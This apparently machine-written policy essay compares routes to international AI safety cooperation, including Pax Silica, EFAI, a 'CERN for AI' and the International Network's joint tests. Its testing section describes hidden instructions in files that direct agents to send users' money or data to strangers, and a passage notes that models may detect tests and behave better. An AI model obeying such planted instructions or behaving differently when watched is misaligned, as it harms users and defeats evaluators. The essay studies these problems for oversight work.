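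On 15 November, the governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. The signatories undertake to protect both sensitive technologies (goods, software and knowledge) and infrastructure such as ports, power systems and communications networks. The declaration does not mention China, but it refers to "hostile actors" who could gain a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, by acquiring the technologies (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

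The State Department's announcement, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduced with the declaration, proposes five working groups but contains no plan for joint research. The groups would cover pro-innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and "SI security and resilience". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but this does not oblige anyone to open a model to a partner. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, said it would help participants share information on where supply chains need diversifying, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*.

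The working group on security and resilience could still become a starting point for joint safety research. Its members would need to agree on how to protect models before studying them together, and a common security standard would remove one reason for refusing access. But the ten signatories are a poor match for Belfield's list. Canada, France, the Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign on 15 November, and two that did, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are not democracies. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within a week.

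This choice of members makes more sense for supply chains, which need money, energy and factories, than for a partnership whose legitimacy is supposed to come from democratic governments. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes similar criticism of the wider initiative as non-binding, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada, but he considers it better placed than the alternatives.

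### Objections from outside and inside the group

A closed group may alarm the states it excludes and make them race harder. The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing closed, exclusive groupings. Belfield's partnership would give China far more reason to object, since it would concentrate the newest chips in one American-led project and keep them from China. He thinks a rival that could not win the race would have to give in, negotiate or threaten. He considers threats ranging from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes.

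He replies that a group with a clear lead can take its time over safety and security. It could also reassure its rivals. Several governments would know when a large training run was due, so a secret run would be harder to arrange, and the group could give China edited versions of its risk assessments and test results.

This explains why the partnership might slow down, but it gives China little reason to do so. If Chinese leaders believe they can still catch up, as Chris McGuire argues, a larger American lead may only persuade them to spend or steal more. Test results would reassure them about accidents but reveal little about how the United States meant to use a model that worked as intended.

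So far, though, an allied bloc has not ended talks with China. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) described continuing plans to exchange warnings and testing methods, and Trump and Xi met four days after the signing. But a supply chain agreement is a milder test than a near-monopoly on training frontier models would be. A consortium that only did safety research would pose less of a threat than Belfield's partnership, because it would not need to train frontier models or buy up the newest chips.

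The objection about spies also applies to a safety consortium. Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield calls him perhaps the most important spy in the Manhattan Project, and recognises that an American official could cite him as a reason to keep allies out. But several of the other atomic spies, including Julius Rosenberg and David Greenglass, were American, so an all-American project would still have had spies.

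Each additional country does add people with access and another government whose vetting may fail. Belfield would put American agencies in charge of security and keep the clusters on American soil. This protects the machines better than it protects what researchers remember, and Fuchs's memory was what made him so useful as a spy. A consortium could reduce the damage with the limits on access that Ho and colleagues suggest. It would still have to accept that some secrets will get out, and restrict the most dangerous techniques to very few people, whatever their nationality.

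The allies also have reason to hesitate, because they may contribute without gaining any control. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project but had no part in its decisions, and the United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946. The F-35 partners fared better, receiving aircraft and contracts, but they did not get the software. Allies can also lose trade. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reported in December that the Netherlands and France opposed an American bill to restrict ASML's sales to China further. The American Congress would decide how much revenue the Dutch company lost.

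A small share may still be a good bargain. Level 3 partners in the F-35 programme could never have developed a stealth fighter for $150 million, and a mid-sized state cannot build a frontier model for a comparable share of the cost. The value of a share depends on whether the state receives something it could not simply buy. An F-35 partner could at least expect an aircraft. A government that wants to study AI safety gains little from a model its citizens can already use by subscription, so in return for its payment it should get testing with safeguards off, access to the weights on secure machines, or posts for its researchers inside the project.

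The allies would do best to settle these terms before they joined. Belfield expects them to negotiate agreements beforehand, and his plan to expand in stages would let B, C and D withhold the money for each new cluster until their researchers had received the promised access to the previous model. This would work only if A needed the money, which it might not. The eight partners in the F-35 programme together supplied less than a tenth of the development cost. An ally with a machine or a factory that A could not replace would therefore be in a much stronger position than one that offered only cash.

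## The case for a consortium of mid-sized states

Mid-sized states could fund a consortium of their own instead of paying into a project led by the United States, and study models that no foreign company or government could take away. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ambitious version, a partnership that would train its own frontier models. Its 29 authors include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government.

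### Dependency or weakness

The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to Abecassis and colleagues. They also cite October 2025 figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large computing clusters. American clusters had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six G7 members had the equivalent of 79,000 combined.

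On this view, the gap leaves other countries to choose between dependency and weakness. Suppose state C runs its tax office and hospitals on company X's models. X, or the government of A, could then copy sensitive data, impose worse terms or withhold the newest version. Private firms can sometimes switch suppliers, but citizens cannot choose a different tax office. C could avoid this by using less AI, but its companies and armed forces might then fall far behind those of A and E.

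C could also download an open model. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences restrict what users may do (Meta's bans most military applications of its Llama models), and that security agencies would probably press companies to stop releasing open models once these became dangerous enough. A country that always follows is also at an economic disadvantage, because its economy runs on weaker models while the leaders earn the money to build the next ones. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that only a partnership would give mid-sized states frontier models and sovereignty at a manageable cost.

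A government can reduce its dependence on any one supplier by buying from several and keeping an open model in reserve, which will keep working even if its developer releases no more. Some mid-sized states can also make threats of their own, as the Netherlands could by withholding ASML's lithography machines. But dependence affects safety research more directly, because a government that relies on a foreign developer's models can learn about their dangers only what the developer and its home government allow. This is why several foreign governments had to ask for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

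### How the partnership would work

Abecassis and colleagues call the members "AI bridge powers" but do not list them. The term means countries that have researchers, data and computing power but could not keep up a frontier programme alone. This could cover South Korea, India, Canada and much of Europe. The founders would still have to decide which of these countries trust each other enough to share a model's weights.

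The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, so that enough good researchers worked in one place. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could grow with their contributions. They would keep the intellectual property they owned before joining and share what they made together, including trade secrets, which matter more than patents in frontier AI. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Other countries could take part as research partners, with less access than the founders. Appointed managers would run the partnership, overseen by member states, without waiting for consensus on every decision.

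Pooling resources makes economic sense because training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards. Ten countries that train one model together can each pay a tenth of the price, whereas each country's cost of running the model grows with its own use. But members that contribute different things need an exchange rate for their contributions, and the proposal does not give one. If one country supplies chips and another supplies researchers, they will have to agree on how many hours of computing are worth one scientist's salary.

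The partnership would also need to attract researchers. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This overstates how many are available, since it includes, for example, a French scientist who has spent her career in California. To bring her home, the partnership would have to offer competitive pay and enough computing power to do comparable work.

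### The "CERN for AI" plan

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a more European institution. The first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later at lower tiers of membership, which would protect sensitive technology.

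The institution would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, build promising approaches into advanced systems, develop applications and work on hardware. Safety is more central to this plan than to most others, since the first of its four areas is interpretability and reliability. Programme directors would run open projects with universities and companies, while in-house teams would do the work that needed tighter security. A board of member representatives, advised by two independent expert boards, would guard the mission, and the member countries would keep ultimate control.

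The think tank put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or €10–12 billion a year. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, spends around €13 billion a year on all fields of science. The EU has so far spent far less on joint AI research. Its virtual institute RAISE, a distributed network of researchers, will receive €107 million, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, has promised much larger sums for computing centres, an investment she called "akin to a CERN for AI", according to European Interest's *EU' InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. But these centres will sell or lend computing power to many users and have no common research programme.

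Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a public body through which the EU carries out research together with governments or companies. Its legal basis would be Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EuroHPC, which buys Europe's public supercomputers, is a Joint Undertaking, and Britain belongs to it despite having left the EU. A Joint Undertaking can draw directly on the EU budget, but the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, must pass a regulation to create one.

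### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

Under the initiative, a consortium of states will pool their computing capacity and hold shares in a separate non-profit company that runs the laboratory. The company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* put the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years. The founding partners include AMD,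 the American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group Schwarz. They will contribute money, computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering adding 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years.

The announcement leaves much of the charter open. It does not state each company's share or how much cash the laboratory will receive. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributed the whole €800 million to AMD and Schwarz Digits, while Libnanews attributed it to the private partners in general. The founders have not said how they will divide processor hours among the member states or which computing centres will supply those hours. They want to practise open science and to found companies on some of the results, but they have not chosen licences for the findings,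 models or weights. A state that joins now therefore cannot know whether it will receive more than an outsider who reads the publications.

EFAI is a general research laboratory, and nobody has announced a safety programme for it. Its first themes are models of the physical world (which predict, for example, how a scene changes after an action), new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* said its purpose was to work on frontier models and so reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Some of this work could improve safety, since a robot that predicts the effects of its actions may cause fewer accidents. But the published themes do not include testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the management has not yet chosen the first projects. For now, EFAI is useful mainly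 as an example of a structure that a safety consortium could copy.

### How EU law would govern admission

The states are setting up their part of EFAI as a European digital infrastructure consortium, or EDIC. The EU created this legal form in 2022, in the decision that set its digital targets for 2030. At least three member states must apply, and the Commission then decides whether to establish the consortium. Member states that contribute money or other resources can become voting members. Other member states may join later on fair and reasonable terms, or attend as non-voting observers.

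The founders present EFAI as open to further states. They have a legal duty to keep it open to EU countries, so the seven could not exclude Spain or Sweden if either accepted fair terms. Britain, Canada and Japan have no such right, because an EDIC may admit non-EU countries, international organisations and companies only if its statutes provide for it. The EU members must also jointly hold a majority of the votes, however much the others pay.

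EU members must hold a majority of the votes in a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which makes it a poor fit for the worldwide partnership that Abecassis and colleagues want. If Canada, South Korea and India supplied most of the chips, the EU members could still outvote them on how the chips were used. A treaty like CERN's could give all members equal votes, but their parliaments would normally have to ratify it, which could take years. Alternatively, the non-EU states could join an EDIC as associates and negotiate a separate contract guaranteeing them a share of the computing time and access to the models.

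EFAI's separate laboratory also allows some participation without membership. Its advisory committee includes Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, although Switzerland is not a founding state. The committee will help choose the laboratory's management and draft the rules for allocating public resources. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee serve as individuals, so their governments gain no claim to the results.

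A consortium funded by Horizon Europe must also follow that programme's rules on who can take part. Researchers in non-EU countries associated with the programme can normally apply on the same terms as those in member states. But for projects that concern the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security, the Commission may limit a call for proposals to organisations in the EU, or to those in the EU and selected other countries. In exceptional cases it may also exclude foreign-controlled organisations within the EU. The Commission decides on these restrictions separately for each call, so a British laboratory could take part in one project and be excluded from the next.

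Frontier AI safety could easily be treated as a security matter. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to keep British, Swiss and Israeli researchers out of some quantum and space projects, although they had worked with EU partners in these fields for years. Britain and Switzerland are two of the three partners that Petropoulos and colleagues describe as trusted. A consortium that wants to rely on their researchers should therefore secure their access in its founding agreement rather than leave it to the terms of each funding call. It should also prepare for new rules, because another programme will succeed Horizon Europe in 2028, soon after EFAI expects to begin work.

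### The gap in computing power

Since safety research can use smaller models, the computing gap matters most for a consortium that wants to train at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues projected what the leading developers would spend on one training run and on one computing cluster:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
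| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

On these figures, the "CERN for AI" budget, worth roughly $35–40 billion, would pay for the leading cluster of 2028 and leave at least $14 billion for staff, electricity and other costs. EFAI's resources for its whole first phase would not be enough for one leading training run in 2027, the year it hopes to open. Its 100 million processor hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running continuously, less than half the number in Jupiter, a German public supercomputer.

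The projections may be far too low. They extrapolate from past growth rates, and the paper quotes a warning that this method is unreliable. It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. If the higher forecasts are more accurate, even the "CERN for AI" budget would buy only a fraction of a leading cluster.

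The EU's main answer to the gap is up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them to have more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the EU invited bids only in July 2026. *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that the EU would choose the winners in early 2027 and that the centres should open within 18 months of signing their contracts. Most will therefore probably open in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Four would have 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three would have 40,000 to 100,000, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, which cited Politico. If all seven are built, they would have 220,000 to 600,000 chips in total, but start-ups, industry, universities and public authorities will all want to use them. €4 billion of the public money is also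 uncertain, because it depends on negotiations over the next EU budget.

European politics also tends to spread chips across countries. Each bid needs the support of at least one national government, and ten governments are backing bids. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reported that an earlier call for ideas drew proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. Governments can defend spending on a data centre at home more easily than on one abroad, but a frontier training run works best with as many chips as possible in one place. Petropoulos and colleagues criticise the EU's existing "AI factories", smaller centres built around public supercomputers, for lacking the scale and concentration that frontier work needs.

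Those who think Europe can still catch up often cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company that came close to the frontier with much less money than its American rivals. German digital minister Karsten Wildberger called catching up difficult but possible in dpa-AFX's *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich* (2026). He pointed to the French company Mistral, whose newest model he said had around a trillion parameters, five times as many as before. DeepSeek shows that a clever developer can get close with less money, but it is weaker evidence that one can stay close, because richer companies can adopt the same techniques and use more chips.

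Wildberger's government also plans to pay a symbolic one euro for a stake in Cohere, a Canadian developer that agreed in September to merge with the German start-up Aleph Alpha. In return, Cohere has promised, among other things, to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany. Canada has put in about €1 billion, according to *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, almost as much as EFAI's announced resources. A company can move faster than seven governments and already has staff and customers. But Abecassis and colleagues expect such national champions to stay behind the frontier and to need foreign owners who might weaken their independence. A company doing safety research may also keep embarrassing findings about its own model to itself.

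### Dependence on American chips

A consortium that trained its own models would still need chips from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues admit this only in their notes, where they assume the partnership could keep buying them. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, and in October 2026 the German government announced a cooperation with Nvidia. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) considered that deal sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. They thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications, which is an argument against trying to match the largest general models.

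Members of the European Parliament and industry representatives have also asked whether the gigafactories will prolong dependence on foreign technology. A senior Commission official told reporters that American suppliers were everywhere, but that others might contribute when the centres replaced their first chips. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reported hopes that steady demand from the centres would encourage European companies to design processors and eventually make them in Europe.

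Dependence on chips is still easier to live with than dependence on models. X can close an account within minutes, whereas chips in a European data centre keep working after a dispute with Washington. That would change if the chips needed regular certificates from an American authority to keep running, as in one design Haydn Belfield discussed for his allied partnership. If no certificates were required, an export ban would leave the consortium with machines that aged but stayed usable for several years. Safety researchers could do a good deal with them, but a project meant to stay at the frontier would need new chips sooner.

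### Training one model in several countries

If no member has enough chips in one place, the consortium could train a single model across several countries. In ordinary training, each chip processes part of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine their results, update the weights and start again, many thousands of times. This exchange is fast inside one data centre. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, a full exchange is two terabytes, which would take 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the sites had to wait for this after every step, the chips would be idle most of the time.

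The sites can avoid most of the waiting by communicating less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. In DeepMind's experiments, the method matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, on models with at most 400 million weights. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines across three continents. So distance is not a fundamental obstacle, but that model had only a hundredth of the weights that Wildberger attributed to Mistral's newest model.

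Abecassis and colleagues also cite a French-British project on federated learning, in which computing centres contribute to the same training run while each keeps control of its own data. This could help with hospital records, which may not be allowed to leave the country. They concede that a concentrated cluster will still perform slightly better. Later stages of training are easier to divide, because sites can generate and grade a model's answers separately and send back only the results. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that these later stages now drive much of the progress in AI, which improves the prospects of a scattered consortium.

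Security may be a bigger problem than speed. With DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the weights, so a thief needs to break into only the least protected site. Each host country also has the highest level of access, whatever grade of participation the charter gives it. A government that left the consortium could keep its copy, although the others could carry on with theirs. If B, C and D trained a model together, they would therefore need common security rules at every site, and should let a country host training only if they would trust it with the finished model. The gigafactory call allows centres spread over several countries, so European governments could test such rules on less dangerous models first.

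### Whether safety research needs its own frontier model

Owning a frontier model does not help with every kind of safety research. A European laboratory that wants to know whether OpenAI's newest model can design a toxic chemical has to test that model, so access to a European one does not help. Much interpretability research needs model weights but not the latest ones, as Ho and colleagues argued for their AI Safety Project. Researchers can download open models for this.

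Controlling the training is a greater advantage. Companies that publish a model's weights often don't release the training data, so outsiders can't trace a dangerous behavior to its source. A consortium could train several small models that differ only in their data, or deliberately train a flaw into one model and check whether the consortium's tests detect it. Such experiments need many training runs, but each run can cost a tiny fraction of a frontier run.

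The best argument for a frontier model is that findings from small models may not hold for large ones. Petropoulos and colleagues note that OpenAI has admitted current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems. A capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which a weaker model could not do. Researchers without access to the most capable models might then declare a method safe even though it fails on those models, where it is most needed.

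The seriousness of this problem depends on how far open models lag behind the leading ones. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at more than six months in one place, and at three months for certain capabilities in another. Either delay would let safety researchers study nearly current models without paying to train them. They would learn of some dangers months after companies released the models that had them, but a consortium that trained its own model would probably be late too, since its proponents expect it to trail the leaders at first. Open models are an unreliable basis for a lasting programme, however, because developers or governments may stop their release. The consortium could download each new model while it is available, and keep enough engineers and chips to train its own later.

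A new frontier developer might also speed up the race that safety researchers want to slow. The Centre for Future Generations replied, in a comment on an earlier Frontier AI Initiative, that a public-private non-profit would be shielded from the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". That is plausible for commercial pressure. But Abecassis and colleagues also promise members stronger armed forces and more weight in negotiations with the United States and China, and governments that join for these reasons will want capable models quickly. At the EFAI summit, von der Leyen cited US and Chinese restrictions on access to leading technology to justify European investment, according to HotNews' *„Urgența" situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. A consortium limited to safety research would have less reason to hurry, but also a weaker claim on defence and industry budgets.

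EFAI could also supply such a consortium with computing power. If EFAI's founders set aside a tenth of the planned processor time for safety, researchers would have more than 1,100 chips running all year. That is far too little to train a frontier model, but enough to run large open models and train many small ones. The founders have not yet chosen the laboratory's management or fixed its first programmes, so they could still reserve this time. They could also write a place for the British and Canadian safety institutes into the statutes.

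## The case for a network of national institutes instead of a joint laboratory

Each country in a consortium could run its own AI safety institute, with its own staff and secrets, and exchange methods and findings with the others without building a joint laboratory. Supporters of this arrangement argue that a joint laboratory takes years to negotiate, costs billions and gives thieves a single target.

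A network is quicker to set up than a joint laboratory. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments declared that they intended to cooperate on AI safety science. Six months later, ten institutes and government offices launched a network, and three of them had already led a trial test of an AI model. CERN, a joint laboratory, had no working accelerator until 1957, four years after its founders signed their convention. The founders of a network also don't have to decide what a joint laboratory would be for, and RAND found no consistent opinion on that question.

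The argument that a network protects better against theft is less clear-cut. Suppose the institute in state B finds a way to bring out a dangerous skill in company X's model. It can warn C and D that the skill exists and keep the technique to itself, so a spy in C's institute would find only the warning. A joint laboratory could do something similar by dividing its work into compartments, but several governments would have to agree on whom to admit to each one. But B, C and D have three buildings to guard instead of one, and whatever they share is only as safe as it is at the most careless institute, so a network protects secrets well as long as its members share few of them.

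A network also has no models of its own, so B's institute could lose access to X's model, as the British institute did in September 2026. A joint laboratory that trained its own models would at least have those to study.

### The International Network

A network of national institutes already exists. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and helping other countries take part. The plans for all four contain the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has promised to share any particular result.

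The statement has no rule for admitting new members, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed the same ten members in July 2026. China, India and all the countries of Latin America and the Middle East are absent. Kenya is the only African member, and most European states take part only through the EU. In 2024, Adan and colleagues suggested a lesser status for outsiders such as China. They also suggested that the members set up a joint fund, which could pay for a secretariat and support working groups whose members lacked resources.

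In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, made Britain their coordinator and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government said the name reflected the group's evolving priorities, and stressed that people must trust AI before they will adopt it. The new name drops the word "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out, and describes a narrower job. An institute can measure how often a model helps with fraud without finding a way to stop it, and a joint laboratory would exist partly to find one.

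Most of the Network's recent work has been on how to test models. By early 2026 the members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods so that others can repeat it, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions the members had not settled, including how much evaluators should disclose. In Seoul in July, the members presented a first guide for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), make results comparable, and get a model to perform at its best.

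### The joint tests

The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first joint test, just before the Network launched. It covered one model, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presents it as a proof of concept.

The second exercise, in 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore ran the tests in ten languages on its own platform, and other members supplied people who could judge the answers. The languages covered in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) include Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. In Kiswahili, models sometimes answered a harmful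 request with a disclaimer but still gave part of the instructions.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the exercise worked.

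A large model with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights acted as agents. Each received 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, with simulated tools for carrying them out. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Others were innocent requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password. An agent passed if it refused the malicious task, ignored the hidden instruction, or left out the password. Native speakers graded what the agents did, and two other models graded it separately.

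The larger model passed an average of 46% of its tasks, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the second exercise, which used ordinary conversation, pass rates had reached about 99% in the best category. The low rates overstate the safety problem, because an agent could also fail by refusing a benign task or by failing to work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the benign tasks. Each result comes from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Seah and colleagues treat the exercise as a study of how to test agents, rather than a ranking of models.

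The better of the two automated judges disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other disagreed on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When the judges disagreed with the graders, they were usually too lenient. In one task the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Agents occasionally noticed that they were in a simulation, and one invented an identity while warning that such exercises should stay ethical.

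The errors in Telugu and Kiswahili support the case for a network, since its members can draw on native speakers, whereas a laboratory in one country might have relied on the automated judges. Members also ran their own variations. France's institute tried a different model and new instructions for the judges, and South Korea's found that larger models were generally safer, with one exception. But a joint laboratory could also hire Telugu speakers, and much of this exercise was centralised in practice.

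*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses the published records of all three exercises to identify what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models as well. The records show no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Kenya first graded answers in Kiswahili and later wrote ten new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, since Canada is rich. The records do not show whether either country wanted to do more.

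This weakens the claim that a network leaves each institute independent. Kenya could not have repeated the test with what the exercise gave it, and in that respect it was no better off than a junior member of a joint laboratory. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Only two of the twelve African evaluation projects they studied were highly independent, and both teams controlled their own computing and test design. One of them, Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of processor time for a study of speech recognition. Testing a frontier agent takes more computing than that, but far less than training one, so richer members could pay for Kenya to run its own tests without building anything new.

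The exercises may also have stopped. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found none published after July 2025, and the United States did not take part in the last one. The United States has not left the Network, and its standards agency, NIST, published the agreed principles in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. But members who take part only "as appropriate" can let joint work lapse without breaking a promise, while a laboratory with a budget and permanent staff is harder to neglect.

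### The two declarations of autumn 2026

Two groups of governments have since called for more evaluation and more sharing of results. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first appeal on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, "with qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

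The other text came out of a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The French government calls it the *Paris Call*, while the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. They also recognise that the International Network can help make methods and results comparable and available to more countries.

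| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Date of list | 21 September 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Governments | Leaders or foreign ministers of Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
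| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

The Paris list is not quite certain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, including Sakana AI.

Neither the United States nor China is on either list, although the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions. Google and Meta did not sign in Paris. By these lists, eight of the Network's ten members, all but South Korea and the United States, have backed at least one of the two texts, and only Canada has backed both. So most of the governments that want more evaluation have institutes but no leading developers, while most of the models they want to evaluate come from companies under American or Chinese law.

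The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris text lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The wording supports both criticisms. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company could sign without changing what it does. The signatories set no deadline for the repository and did not say who would run it. The September appeal is no firmer, since it leaves "qualified" and "sufficient" undefined and, as Hindustan Times pointed out, creates no agency and no compulsory testing.

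A common format would still be useful, even if it were voluntary. Seah and colleagues could not properly compare their second and third exercises because the models, tasks and languages had changed. If institutes recorded those details in the same way, a researcher in Nairobi could at least tell which results she could compare. How much the repository would contain depends on what governments count as non-sensitive. If they define the term narrowly, the most important findings would be left out.

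### An assessment panel like the IPCC

Kevin Frazier, an American legal scholar, has argued that an assessment body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would suit AI better than a joint laboratory like CERN. Scientists from many countries review published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They report what is known and how confident they are in it, and governments approve the summary line by line.

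Unlike a joint laboratory, a body like this needs no chips and no access to models. It can admit every state, including rivals, because it handles only public findings. A government that has approved a summary will also find it awkward to dispute the science later. The main drawback is that it is slow. The IPCC's last full round of reports took about eight years.

The United Nations has already set up a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 researchers. It published a first assessment in July 2026 and a shorter brief on 21 September, so it can evidently work much faster than the IPCC. Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Finlay would link the panel to the International Network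 so the two could work out together what to measure and how.

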